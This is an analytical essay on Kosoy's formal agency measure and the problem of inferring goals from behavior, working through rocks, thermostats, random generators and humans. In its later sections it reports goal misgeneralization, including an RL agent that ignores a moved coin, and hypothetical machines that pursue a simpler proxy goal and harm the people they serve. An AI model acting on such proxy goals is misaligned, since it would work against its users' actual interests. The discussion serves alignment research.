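Kosoy's later measure, ADAM, replaces the chance of drawing a good policy with the length of the shortest program that does as well as π, and it does not count computation. The ceiling under the simplicity baseline seems to apply to ADAM too, since a short search routine still finds the best policy for any goal.

The argument for that upper bound assumes that the search routine can calculate each policy's performance under ζ. ADAM's environment prior is the Solomonoff prior, which no program can compute, so K(ζ) is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

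A program can still approximate the prior by running every candidate environment for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have produced the observations so far. At any moment some candidates are still running, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce anything, so the approximation can give the wrong answer when a decision depends on them. A policy that runs the approximation for longer, or that has some of the answers built in, can do better.

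Under ADAM, a policy scores high if it does better at something than any short program could, even one with unlimited time to run. This standard is extremely demanding, and it has an awkward consequence for programs that explicitly search for the best action.

### Optimizers with short programs

A commenter on Kosoy's research agenda argued that some very capable agents would get low ADAM scores. Suppose we choose a utility function Û and write a program that approximates AIXI with Û as its goal. The program has a setting n, and a higher n gives a better approximation. One existing scheme, AIXI-tl, limits both the length of the environment programs it considers and the time it spends on them, so n could control those limits. The complete agent takes

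K(Û) + K(n) + c

bits to describe, where c now covers the general algorithm.

The setting can be enormous and still have a short description. The commenter used the Ackermann function A(k, k), which grows so fast that A(4, 4) is already a tower of seven 2s (each the exponent of the one below) minus 3. Nobody could write out its digits, but "A(4, 4)" takes only a few bits. In general, naming A(k, k) takes about log₂ k bits.

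Let Ū be the goal that gives this agent its highest score, under a fixed environment prior. There are two cases:

- Ū is at most c bits shorter than Û, or is longer. The agent is always one of its own rivals, so its score is at most its own length minus K(Ū). That is at most 2c + log₂ k.
- Ū is more than c bits shorter than Û. Consider the same algorithm with Ū as its goal and the same setting. If this second agent does at least as well on Ū as the first one does, it is a rival with a length of about K(Ū) + log₂ k + c, and the score is at most c + log₂ k.

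If the algorithm takes 500 bits and the setting takes 10, the agent's score is at most 1,010, no matter how long its goal is or how close its performance is to perfect. If the goal takes 100,000 bits to state, about 99% of the agent's description adds nothing to its measured agency.

The commenter called this a heuristic argument, not a proof. The second case assumes that an agent built to pursue Ū does at least as well on Ū as an agent built to pursue something else. This may fail for some goals and settings, because both agents are approximations and the one built for another goal could do better by luck. The commenter thought such exceptions would be odd, and that ADAM would be disappointing if it worked only because of them. The same goes for short programs that eventually halt but take more than A(k, k) steps, which no approximation of this kind accounts for.

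If the argument is right, it applies beyond the agents the commenter described, to any agent that could physically exist, including a person, and any goal U. The program "approximate AIXI for U with the setting A(4, 4)" is about c bits longer than U and uses vastly more computing time than the real agent. Unless the real agent happens to do better on U, this program is one of its rivals, so the agent's score for U is at most a little over c. For physically possible agents, the ceiling on scores would then be almost as low under the uncomputable prior as under the simplicity baseline. Kosoy's hope that goals become well defined as the score goes to infinity would apply only to agents that nobody can build.

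*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* predicts that agents with arbitrarily high finite scores exist, because an agent can obtain its own source code by a standard programming trick called quining and then search by brute force for a policy with a high enough score. This should work if the agent can calculate the baseline's probabilities. But with a baseline of 2^(−K), a 600-bit searching program can't have a B much above 600, because a random draw produces the same policy with a probability of about 2^(−600) or more. A higher score would need a longer program, no matter how thorough the search.

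Kosoy agreed that the commenter's point was important and said she was well aware of it, which is why she regards ADAM as a toy model. In a version that used C instead of K, running for A(4, 4) steps would carry a penalty of log₂ A(4, 4) bits, a tower of six 2s that is still far too large to write out. Programs that slow would drop out of the comparison, and a real agent would be compared with programs that could plausibly beat it.

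Kosoy would prefer to base the measure on what she calls a frugal universal prior, a distribution over environments that is rich enough to describe a world like ours but still allows nearly optimal planning with a feasible amount of computing. Nobody has found one. She thinks that putting time limits on ordinary programs works badly because the limits are unrelated to how the programs are structured. She is looking instead for languages that build a model of the world from smaller parts, such as processes that run side by side or on different time scales. She also considers it plausible that deep learning already works with a prior of this kind, though no existing theory of deep learning is good enough to extract it. Until someone finds such a prior, the version of her measure meant for real agents has no definite baseline to compare them with.

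## What the measures say about rocks, thermostats, idle agents and humans

We can also judge a baseline by its results in cases where most people already agree. Few people would say a rock has a goal, a thermostat has one only in a limited sense, and a person clearly has some. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on such judgments when they call an account of what someone wants reasonable, and Kosoy hopes her score will reproduce them. She has not published scores for these cases, so the figures below come from applying the definitions of B and K to invented examples.

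### A rock

A rock can only ever do one thing, so it has only one possible policy. Every random draw returns that policy, and B is 0 for every goal. This includes the contrived function U_π, which is constant here because a rock can't depart from its policy, so every possible history gets a 1. The net score of a goal is then minus its description length, and the constant utility function correctly ranks first, with a score of about −5 under any baseline.

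The verdict on the rock depends on assuming that it has no alternatives. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* uses a rock to show that calling something an expected utility maximizer tells us little, since we can always say that the rock's highest preference is to sit there. But if an observer takes that preference seriously and lists "sit" and "roll" as the rock's two options, the rock becomes an agent that always chooses to sit, and its score changes completely.

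In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy discusses whether an inferred goal stays the same when the machine used to count bits changes, and remarks that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". When B is 0 for every goal, goals are ranked only by description length. "Sit still" might take 10 bits on one machine and "roll downhill" 12, and another machine could reverse the order. If an agent's best goal leads by thousands of bits, the same change of machine leaves it in first place.

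### An agent that does nothing

Suppose a system can act, but at each of 1,000 moments it chooses "nothing" over "something". With a fair-coin baseline, only one policy in 2^1000 does this, which gives 1,000 bits. Stating the goal "always choose nothing" takes about 10 bits, so the net score is about 990. The agent that matched an alternating pattern in 900 of 1,000 places scored 515, so by this measure the idle agent is almost twice as purposeful.

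The score of 990 bits depends on how finely the observer divides up time. If the 1,000 moments are spread over a day and the observer instead counts one choice per second, there are 86,400 choices and the score rises to about 86,390 bits, even though the agent's behavior is the same.

Under a simplicity baseline, a random policy is idle all day with probability about 2^(−10), so the net score is about 0 no matter how finely we divide the day. A resource-bounded baseline gives the same result, because doing nothing is quick to compute as well as simple.

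Even if we were sure that the idle agent wanted something, its behavior would leave the goal badly underdetermined. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* constructed two different utility functions for which the same monotonous policy is optimal. In a simple version, U gives 1 − 2^(−n) to a history that opens with a run of n idle steps, and V gives 1 − 3^(−n). Endless idleness earns the maximum of 1 on both. Suppose the agent must instead choose between exactly one idle step for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of endless idleness and a 40% chance of none. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both functions, but the certain option is worth 0.5 under U and 0.67 under V, so the better choice depends on which function is right. A machine acting for the agent would need to know this and couldn't learn it from the agent's behavior.

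The commenter granted that such a simple policy can't have a high agency score. They suspected the problem also affects high-scoring policies but said an example would be hard to find. So this case doesn't contradict Kosoy's claim that high-scoring agents have well-defined goals.

### Idle on purpose

Some idle systems have goals. A chess computer that nobody is playing does nothing, like a rock, but unlike the rock it would respond if someone moved a pawn. *Discovering Agents* informally defines an agent by this kind of difference. An agent would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

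Kosoy's score can distinguish an idle chess computer from a rock because a policy specifies actions for every possible history, not only the one that occurred. If the environment prior ζ gives some probability to an opponent appearing, the chess computer's expected utility for "win at chess" is much higher than that of a policy that ignores the board. With a resource-bounded baseline, the chess computer's score could be substantial, while the rock's stays near 0.

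An observer who has only the record of a quiet day can't make this comparison. In such cases, PreDCA chooses the program with the highest net score among those that fit the record. On its own, that rule would favor the view that the rock is a chess grandmaster waiting for an opponent. Kosoy also relies on a theory of which computations the universe is running, which should exclude the grandmaster, since presumably nothing in a rock computes chess moves. But the evidence against the grandmaster would then come from the rock's physics rather than its behavior.

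We could also push the system and see what happens. In an online discussion of goals and simplicity, one researcher explained that a policy of always taking action A doesn't seem to pursue A because it does nothing to ensure that it can still take A if something goes wrong. A cat that wants to stay on a chair will resist being lifted off or climb back, while a rock stays wherever it lands. If ζ includes some pushes, the cat's policy scores higher than the rock's on the goal "remain in this spot".

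The hardest case is an ascetic who has resolved never to act, whatever happens. The ascetic's policy, as a function from histories to actions, is the same as that of a device that never responds to anything, so any score that depends only on that function must be the same for both. To separate them, we would have to count the ascetic's thoughts as part of the policy, as Kosoy's fuller theory does, and the score would then depend on how demanding those thoughts were.

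### A thermostat

A simple thermostat turns the heater on when the reading is "cold" and off when it is "warm", so its policy is a table with two entries. If the baseline fills in each entry with a coin flip, there are four possible tables and only one follows this rule, so B is 2 bits. The goal "heat exactly when it is cold" might take 20 bits to state. Because a two-entry table leaves almost nothing to compress, the goal's net score would then be −18, which is lower than the constant utility function's score.

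The result is very different if the baseline flips a coin for every history. Suppose the thermostat takes ten readings, each equally likely to be cold or warm whatever the heater does. (In a real house, the heater affects the next reading, so fewer histories are possible.) There are 2 possible histories at the first reading, 4 at the second and 1,024 at the tenth, or 2,046 in all. A random policy does as well as the thermostat only if it responds correctly in all of them, so B is 2,046 bits and the net score is about 2,026. With 20 readings, the net score exceeds two million.

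This baseline also doesn't favor working thermostats. A stuck thermostat that always turns the heater on perfectly achieves the goal "always turn the heater on". That goal takes perhaps 10 bits to state, so the stuck thermostat scores about 2,036, slightly more than the working one.

A simplicity baseline gives both thermostats about 0, since both follow very short programs. A person who switches on a lamp whenever the room gets dark follows the same kind of rule, but we believe the person wants light because we know they would also open the curtains, change the bulb or look for a candle.

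*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this variety a condition for explaining behavior by goals. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. It is not credible that physiology would reveal anything common to all these behaviors and absent from the animal's others, but they can all be explained by saying that the animal wants food. A thermostat does not meet the condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does. Measured in bits, a goal that covers a hundred different routines can be much shorter than the routines, but the thermostat's goal is no shorter than the single rule it replaces.

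### Does the verdict depend on the observer's frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a thermostat is or isn't an agent only relative to a chosen reference frame. They start from an account of agency with four conditions and argue that each requires a prior commitment.

- **Boundary.** The system must be separate from its surroundings. A person wielding a stick could count as one system with the stick or without it.
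- **Source of action.** The system must produce its own actions, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. Whether a causal model identifies it as the source can depend on which variables the model includes, as *Discovering Agents* also acknowledges.
- **Goal.** The system must meaningfully pursue something. A rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, so we need some principle for dismissing such goals.
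- **Adaptation.** The system's inputs must influence its outputs in pursuit of the goal. A thermostat adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't if we require it to change its rule, because it always responds to the same reading in the same way.

A frame consists of a choice on each of the four points. Abel and colleagues count a preference for simple reward functions, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, among the principles that might determine what counts as a meaningful goal. On this view, Kosoy's score would be part of a frame, so using it would still mean choosing one.

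This is compatible with Kosoy's claim that a change of universal machine alters an ADAM score by at most a constant, because that claim covers only the language in which we write the descriptions. ADAM takes a policy as given, and redrawing the boundary produces a different policy. If we draw the boundary around both a thermostat and the householder who adjusts it, the policy includes everything the householder would do, and no constant limits how much the score can rise.

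The guarantee is also of little use for the thermostat. If switching languages can change a score by 500 bits, a score of 20 bits in one language gives us almost no information. A score of 50,000 bits is still informative, but hardly anyone doubts the answer for a system that scores that high. The choice of language therefore matters most in the borderline cases, which are the ones that make people want a measure.

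Abel and colleagues call the choice of a frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They also suggest preferring the frame that best predicts or explains the system. If some frames predict better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary. For a machine meant to serve a person, though, predictive success may not be enough, since conflicting accounts of what the person wants can predict the same behavior.

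### A random-number generator

One example that Abel and colleagues borrow is a learning program that uses a stream of pseudo-random numbers. We can count the number generator as part of the agent or of its environment. If it is part of the environment, the agent responds to what it observes, as a thermostat does. If it is part of the agent, the agent seems to act at random.

A system that chooses between 0 and 1 a thousand times by flipping a real coin almost certainly produces a list with no description much shorter than the list itself. The contrived goal therefore scores about 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 with a fair-coin baseline. Another goal could fit the list by luck, but the definitions limit how often this happens. For a given goal U, the chance that a random policy scores at least K(U) + k bits over random is at most 2^(−K(U) − k). Adding these chances over all goals gives at most 2^(−k),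 because the weights 2^(−K(U)) sum to no more than 1. So at most about one random list in a thousand has a net score of 10 bits or more for any goal.

This calculation has to use the list that the coin produced, not the coin-flipping rule. The rule has a 2^(−1000) chance of producing 1,000 zeros, so its expected utility for the goal "all zeros" is tiny but positive. Every fixed list except the all-zeros list has an expected utility of exactly 0 for that goal. Compared with fixed lists, the rule would therefore score about 990 bits for a goal it almost never achieves. Kosoy's conjecture that chance rarely produces agency avoids this problem because it scores the fixed policies that a program with coin flips draws, not the program itself.

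A pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output looks random, is harder to classify. If the generator and its starting number take 200 bits, the contrived goal "produce exactly this list" scores 1,000 − 200 = 800 against a fair-coin baseline, and we would have to conclude that the generator is strongly directed at producing its own output. An observer who can't find the generator sees a random list and scores it at about 0. With a simplicity baseline, both observers get about 0, because the short program that produces the list also makes the list more likely under that baseline.

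An online exchange about random agents raised the question of which kind of complexity matters. One participant argued that such agents are extremely simple to build, but only an extremely complex utility function could describe what they do. Another objected that randomness is complicated by definition. The first replied that "return true half the time" is a short program for anything with access to random bits. The objector answered that if the bits come from an outside source, the utility function can refer to that source and be short too.

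That left programs that generate their own numbers, which the objector conceded can be short. Some search programs are probably even shorter, but the objector guessed that they are more complex once running time is included, and thought this was the better measure for agents. Suppose a generator takes 200 bits and runs for 2^20 steps, while a search takes 150 bits and runs for 2^500. Levin's measure, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, gives 220 for the generator and 650 for the search. Plain description length ranks the search below the generator, even though searching is the kind of work we associate with pursuing a goal.

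Levin's measure, unlike K, is computable, but Oliveira (2019) notes in *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity* that the straightforward method takes time exponential in the length of the string. That is infeasible for a list of 1,000 choices, so in practice an observer could easily mistake the output of a good pseudorandom generator for coin flips.

The next table compares these systems with the agent that matched a pattern in 900 places and the agent that typed a working code into a safe. It gives approximate net scores in bits for the best goal under each baseline.

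| System | Best goal with fair coins | Fair coin, with K | Simplicity baseline, with K | Resource-bounded baseline, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock with one possible action | None (constant utility) | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Idle agent, 1,000 choices | Do nothing | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Working thermostat, ten readings | Heat exactly when cold | 2,026 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck thermostat, ten readings | Always heat | 2,036 | 0 | 0 |
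| Coin flips, 1,000 choices | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudo-random generator | Produce this list | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern matched in 900 places | Match the pattern | 515 | 0 | 0 |
| Code typed into a safe | Open the safe | 1,500 | at most 20 | 1,500 |

With fair coins, both thermostats rank above the agent that opened the safe. The resource-bounded baseline comes much closer to common sense, since only the safe opener gets a substantial score. But it gives the same score to a rock and to someone who tries to alternate between 0 and 1 and slips a tenth of the time. That person has a goal in the ordinary sense, but it is an easy one, and a measure that rewards only difficult achievements can't distinguish having an easy goal from having none.

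### Humans

A person's score depends first on what we count as the person's policy. Kosoy asks whether its inputs and outputs should be light on the retina and muscle contractions, electrical potentials at the surface of the brain, or only those of the cortex. Inner speech might belong to the policy too. There is also no record of what a person would do in situations that never arise. Kosoy proposes combining her theory of which computations the universe is running with ADAM, which would pick out the computations that are agents. This "agent detector" would find the policy's boundary, so no one would have to draw it. It is only a proposal, and she says she doesn't know what result it would give for people.

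Many researchers doubt that people have utility functions at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists years of criticism of using preferences and utility functions to represent what people want, along with parallel debates in economics, decision theory and philosophy. It concludes that the dominant practice in AI alignment does not yet reflect this criticism.

Kosoy calls the objection that humans have no utility function "deeply unconvincing". She suspects that much of the behavioral economics behind it would not replicate, though she doesn't say which findings she has in mind. Where the findings do hold up, she falls back on her point that people tend to correct a bias once they learn of it. Instead of treating biases as preferences, she attributes them to some combination of three things:

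- limited computing power or information;
- deviations that would vanish as the agent's capabilities or experience grow;
- random noise, or some other effect that isn't part of the person's thinking.

She also defends expected utility itself. In her view, theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's are evidence for it but not conclusive proof. She thinks the stronger evidence is the large body of successful theory built on it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She asks critics to produce a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't handle.

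Someone who sets an alarm for six and switches it off at six looks like two agents with different goals, or one whose goals change overnight. Kosoy says the theory may need extending to such cases, or may need no change, because the parts of a person could coordinate well enough to behave like a single agent. She prefers to start with the simplest model and complicate it only once it is well understood and clearly inadequate. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't show that the simple model fits people. If their parts coordinated well, they would get up, but many people knowingly switch off the alarm and do it again the next day.

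The opposing view is that a description of the goal would be hardly any shorter than a description of the behavior. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* makes this claim about humans and describes their goals as a collection of evolutionary accidents. A commenter in another discussion guessed that a utility function expressing a person's actual behavior would be at least about as complex as the human genome and would still contain gaps and exploitable inconsistencies.

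The genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. A person who chooses between two options every waking second for 70 years makes about 1.5 billion choices. With a fair-coin baseline and a score based only on the choices actually made, B can't exceed 1.5 billion bits, so a six-billion-bit goal would score below −4 billion and would be longer than a list of the choices themselves.

That calculation rules out a goal that has to account for everything a person does, but Kosoy's score doesn't require one. The telos margin allows only goals for which the behavior is exactly optimal, so every quirk has to go into the goal or into the description of the remaining behavior. Under the net score, a much shorter goal such as "stay healthy and see the children do well" can do better if the person serves it far better than random policies do. Even if an exact description of a person's behavior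 is as long as the critics say, a fairly short goal could still have a high net score, and Kosoy could be right that people have goals worth inferring.

### What it would take to score a person

Nobody has calculated a net score for a human being. To calculate one, a researcher would need a boundary between the person and the environment, an environment prior, and a model of how the person would act in situations that never came up. The researcher would then have to estimate how well the person does on each candidate goal and how hard it is to match that performance.

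Drawing random policies and counting the successes works only for very small scores, because at 60 bits about one draw in 10^18 succeeds. For higher scores we would have to reason about the program that matches the person in the fewest bits. Under a resource-bounded baseline, which adds bits for time and memory to a program's length, any program that matches the person gives an upper limit on the score. Suppose a chess program takes 50,000 bytes, or 400,000 bits, including the code that trains it, and the rules for checkmate take 800 bits. A year's training on a very fast computer adds about 85 bits for time. If we ignore memory, anyone the program can match scores at most 400,000 + 85 − 800, or about 399,000 bits, for "win at chess". A shorter program that played as well would lower the limit.

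A lower bound on a person's score is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that no simple program does as well as the person. No general method can show this for K, and for resource-bounded complexity the search is infeasible. At present, the best available evidence would be indirect, such as repeated failures to build a simple system that runs a household or raises a child as well as an ordinary parent does. This evidence would also cover only one goal at a time, and a person's score depends on whichever goal gives the highest value, including goals nobody has thought to test.

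## Simple goals that beat the intended one

A baseline that accounts for computation can stop the contrived goal from winning, but the goal that wins instead may be short, concern the outside world and fit the behavior well without being what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann built their examples from contrived goals, but a goal that looks sensible can also lead a machine to serve someone badly.

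### Trading length against fit

Let U be the intended goal and V a simpler one. V has the higher net score whenever

K(U) − K(V) > B(π, U) − B(π, V)

In words, V wins if it saves more bits of description than it loses in bits over random.

Suppose an observer watches a parent choose between pairs of products in a shop. The parent's real goal U, "keep the family healthy", takes 400 bits, mostly to describe health. The goal V, "buy vegetables", takes 140. The parent picks the product that U favors 95.4% of the time and the one that V favors 90% of the time. Compared with a fair-coin baseline, these rates save about 0.73 and 0.53 bits per choice. U therefore gains 0.2 bits on V per choice and makes up its 260-bit disadvantage after 260 / 0.2 = 1,300 choices.

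| Choices observed | U's advantage in fit (bits) | V's saving in length (bits) | Higher net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 260 | V, by 240 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 260 | V, by 60 |
| 1,300 | 260 | 260 | Tie |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 260 | U, by 740 |

At three choices a day, the tie comes after about 14 months. If the two goals rarely led the parent to different choices, so that U's advantage averaged only 0.004 bits per choice, the tie would come after 65,000 choices, or 59 years. If they always led to the same choice, U's advantage per choice would be zero and V would keep its 260-bit lead however long the observer watched.

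Using coin flips as the baseline keeps this arithmetic simple, but it may make a long record look more informative than it is. With a resource-bounded baseline, further choices add bits only if they make the behavior harder to match. If a short, fast program could shop as well as the parent does, B soon stops growing, and V may stay ahead even though the parent continues to favor U.

### Evolved drives and reproductive fitness

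*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that leads to nearly the same optimal behavior as the true goal in most training situations, but to radically different behavior in some new ones. Human evolution is an example.

Natural selection favored people whose genes spread, so an observer of early humans might conclude that they wanted to spread their genes. That goal is shorter to describe than the drives people actually have, such as hunger, fear of death, and a desire for company and for their children to do well. Schulz (2014) examines the claim that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order, for instance by the calories in different foods. When they do, the longer list of drives fits people's choices no better, so a simplicity prior favors the shorter goal.

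Contraception is evidence that people pursue their drives rather than the spread of their genes. Suppose the gene-spreading goal is 2,000 bits shorter to describe than the drives, and each decision to use contraception favors the drives by one bit. The observer would need 2,000 such decisions before ranking the drives first. Until then, a machine acting on the observer's conclusion would throw away people's contraceptives.

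Reproductive fitness may not fit behavior this well. Paternotte (2020) notes that many people believe organisms act as if they maximized inclusive fitness (which counts effects on relatives as well as on the organism's own offspring), but nobody has formally established it. The real goals might also have a shorter description than a list of drives suggests. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that needing a separate rule of thumb for each new kind of interaction may burden an organism so much that evolution favors agents that consistently optimize one utility function, which can take others' interests into account. If so, it would take fewer decisions to tell the real goal from the proxy.

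If we try to infer from a record of our ancestors' meals what natural selection was shaping them to do, the intended answer is "spread their genes", but a simple drive such as "eat sweet things" could beat it. People who train AI systems face the same problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that learned to play a video game where a coin usually lay at the end of each level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level.

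Once the coin has moved, the net score correctly gives "go to the end" as the agent's goal. The designers intended a different goal, but the score measures only what the agent pursues. The case before the coin moves is more troubling because both goals fit the behavior equally well. "Go to the end" is probably shorter, since it needs no description of a coin, and the score would give the same answer for an agent that had learned to want the coin.

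### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. "Eat vegetables" is the shorter goal, and it fits her choices just as well as long as vegetables are the healthiest food available. A simplicity prior will therefore favor it at least until Alice comes across a healthy dessert.

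Marklund and colleagues show that a machine that values the means can produce the worst possible outcome, even though it will help with those means. Their example has three states, which we can picture as working, queueing at an airport and being on holiday. Each step at work gives a reward of 0, each step in the queue gives −1, and the holiday gives a large reward M. From the queue, the agent can go on holiday or stay in the queue. After the holiday it returns to work, where chances to travel are rare.

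Suppose a full round takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them at work, and M is 20. An agent that takes every holiday earns 19 points per round, or 0.19 per step. Suppose a second agent has learned all the rewards correctly except that it gives the queue +1 instead of −1. Under its learned rewards, taking every holiday earns 21 points per round, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the queue earns 1 per step. So it stays in the queue forever and loses 1 point per step under the true rewards, which is the worst any policy can do.

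Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this example. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of a state's true reward and its value, which also counts the rewards the state leads to. The machine will stay in the queue, however small the weight on value, if M is large enough and chances to travel are rare enough. They also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can recover the value function, up to a constant, if people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead. They expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in, but have not proved it.

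The net score offers some protection because it depends on whole histories. Someone who could linger in the queue but always moves on does badly at the goal "be in a queue", so that goal scores almost nothing. But if every queue leads straight to a plane, someone who takes as many holidays as possible also queues as often as possible, so queuing and taking holidays fit their behavior equally well as goals. This resembles MacDermott and colleagues' finding that an agent looks at least as directed toward the steps on the way to a target as toward the target.

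### Situations the policy never reaches

Two goals can explain a person's behavior equally well but assign different values to situations the person always avoids. Suppose a climber always turns back before the weather worsens. The goal "come home unhurt" explains this, and so does the longer goal "come home alive, and unhurt if possible". Both give coming home unhurt a value of 1 and death a value of 0, but injury is worth 0 under the first goal and 0.9 under the second. Because the climber always comes home unhurt, both goals fit the behavior equally well, and a simplicity prior favors the shorter one.

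Then a sudden storm traps the climber, and a rescue machine has to choose between a route that is certain to injure them and one with a 20% chance of death. The risky route is worth 0.8 under either goal. The route that injures them is worth 0.9 under the longer goal and 0 under the shorter one, so a machine with the shorter goal takes the risky route.

Kosoy hoped that ideal agents would leave less room for such disagreements. She considered a policy π that is optimal under the Solomonoff prior (in other words, an AIXI) for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, and conjectured that the two must be locally equivalent. Under her definition, every infinite history x has some point after which all histories y that share x's beginning up to that point satisfy

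U₁(y) = αU₂(y) + β

for some constants α > 0 and β, which may differ from one x to another. Rescaling a utility function in this way never changes which gamble is better. Kosoy asked only for local equivalence because a small change in rewards that happens a limited number of times might not affect the best policy.

A commenter asked whether the condition should be even looser, since squaring a utility function that runs from 0 to 1 leaves its maximum in the same place. Kosoy answered that squaring changes expected values. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.7 is better than a 60% chance of 1, but after squaring, the guaranteed option is worth only 0.49, which is less than the gamble's 0.6.

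The commenter also asked whether a strange Go position that a good player never reaches could be worth −1.01 instead of −1 without changing the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that this idea refutes the conjecture. Suppose U₂ equals U₁, except that U₂ is always 0 after some action that π never takes. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't make that action more attractive, and π remains optimal. But if U₁ varies after that action, rescaling U₂ can't produce U₁, because U₂ is constant there.

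She suggested several possible repairs:

- **Let utility depend only on observations, not actions.** The two utility functions that both favor endless idleness are a counterexample, with identical observations in place of idle steps, because α would have to be (3/2)^n for every large n at once. A version of the conjecture for high-scoring agents might survive.
- **Let rewards depend only on the state of the world.** Nobody has yet shown whether this rescues the conjecture.
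- **Compare the utility functions only on histories that π can produce.** Kosoy notes that this may not be enough for a machine that is meant to do better than the person, and so will act differently.
- **Require π to be optimal even after actions it would never take.** This would settle the climber's case, but it is unclear how to extend the requirement to agents that fall short of optimal.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning has mapped a related ambiguity exactly, for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the reward functions that yield a policy π:

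r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and ν is any function of time and state that equals 0 at the end. If ν is 0 everywhere, the reward is log π, which is higher for actions the agent takes more often, so the contrived goal belongs to this family. Other choices of ν add terms that cancel over a whole history, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state.

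*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise concludes that expert behavior alone identifies a reward only up to such a function of the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results like this to infinite sets of states and actions, where the reward may also change on sets that the optimal policy never visits.

The ambiguity in ν is harmless if the machine acts in the same environment as the person. But the formula contains an expectation over the next state, and a machine with faster transport or stronger arms would reach different next states. The extra terms would then no longer cancel, and two reward functions that explain the person's behavior equally well could imply conflicting actions for the machine. *Efficient Reward Identification* selects candidate rewards that are sparse or have a simple matrix structure,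 which is another form of Occam's razor.

### Goals that leave out details

A goal can also win by leaving out a condition that rarely matters. Suppose someone picks one of two films every evening and wants comedies, but never ones that involve cruelty to animals. The cruelty condition takes 30 bits to state and settles one choice in every hundred, when both films are comedies and one is cruel. With a fair-coin baseline, each of these choices adds one bit to the full goal's score and nothing to the score of the plain goal "watch comedies". The full goal therefore needs 3,000 evenings, or about eight years, to make up for its extra 30 bits.

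If a person never makes mistakes, a condition in the inferred goal gains one bit each time it settles a choice, regardless of the stakes. So a mild dislike of subtitles that comes up every week would enter the inferred goal long before a horror of something that comes up once a decade. Many of the things people care about most are disasters they rarely have to make choices about.

Some accounts of Kosoy's proposal treat the preference for short goals as a way to remove biases, on the view that a person's real values are simpler than those values combined with their mistakes. This is plausible for mistakes unrelated to what the person wants. But a preference for simplicity removes details whether they are errors or values, and a complicated exception to a general rule can look the same to an observer whether it is an error or a value.

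A machine pursuing the shortened goal would also do things the person never did. The film viewer can choose only from what is showing, but a machine that could commission films would seek the best comedy, cruel or not. A more capable machine would more often face situations that the person's recorded choices don't cover.

### Learning from people who fall short

Unskilled behavior makes the right goal harder to find, even though a less skilled person has more to gain from a competent helper. Suppose the parent in the shop is much less consistent, picking the product that U favors 60% of the time and the one that V favors 58%. U's advantage falls from 0.2 bits per choice to about 0.01, so the two goals tie after about 25,000 choices instead of 1,300.

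Kosoy worries about the limiting case, where only agents with infinite scores reveal their goals exactly, and those agents leave a machine nothing to improve. She uses "superimitation" to mean pursuing an agent's goals significantly better than the agent does. To make it possible, she looks for an advantage the machine could have even over an agent that makes the best of its own abilities.

One option is to give the machine more actions and observations than the person has, and evaluate them by translating them into the person's terms. But an AI that has the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is not the same as a person enjoying themselves. In another version, the machine acts alongside the person and sees everything they see and do. Kosoy objects that this rewards the machine for creating pleasant illusions, and that nobody knows how to observe a person so completely. She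 also finds both versions disappointing, because the machine would outdo people only by having better inputs and outputs.

She prefers to give the machine faster hardware. The person's goal could then be inferred because they think well for the speed of their brain, and the machine would do better because it can run more calculations. This separates the skill that reveals a goal from the computing power that helps achieve it, which seems right. But it still assumes that people do nearly as well as their brains allow, and the parent who is right 60% of the time may not.

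False beliefs cause a different kind of error. A player who wrongly thinks that lever A usually pays will pull A, and an observer who uses the true odds will conclude that the player likes lever A more than coins. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats mistakes as the result of false beliefs about how actions affect the world, and estimates those beliefs from behavior. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, the method gave a more accurate model of what people intended. ADAM can also vary an agent's beliefs, but an observer then has one more thing to infer from the same behavior.

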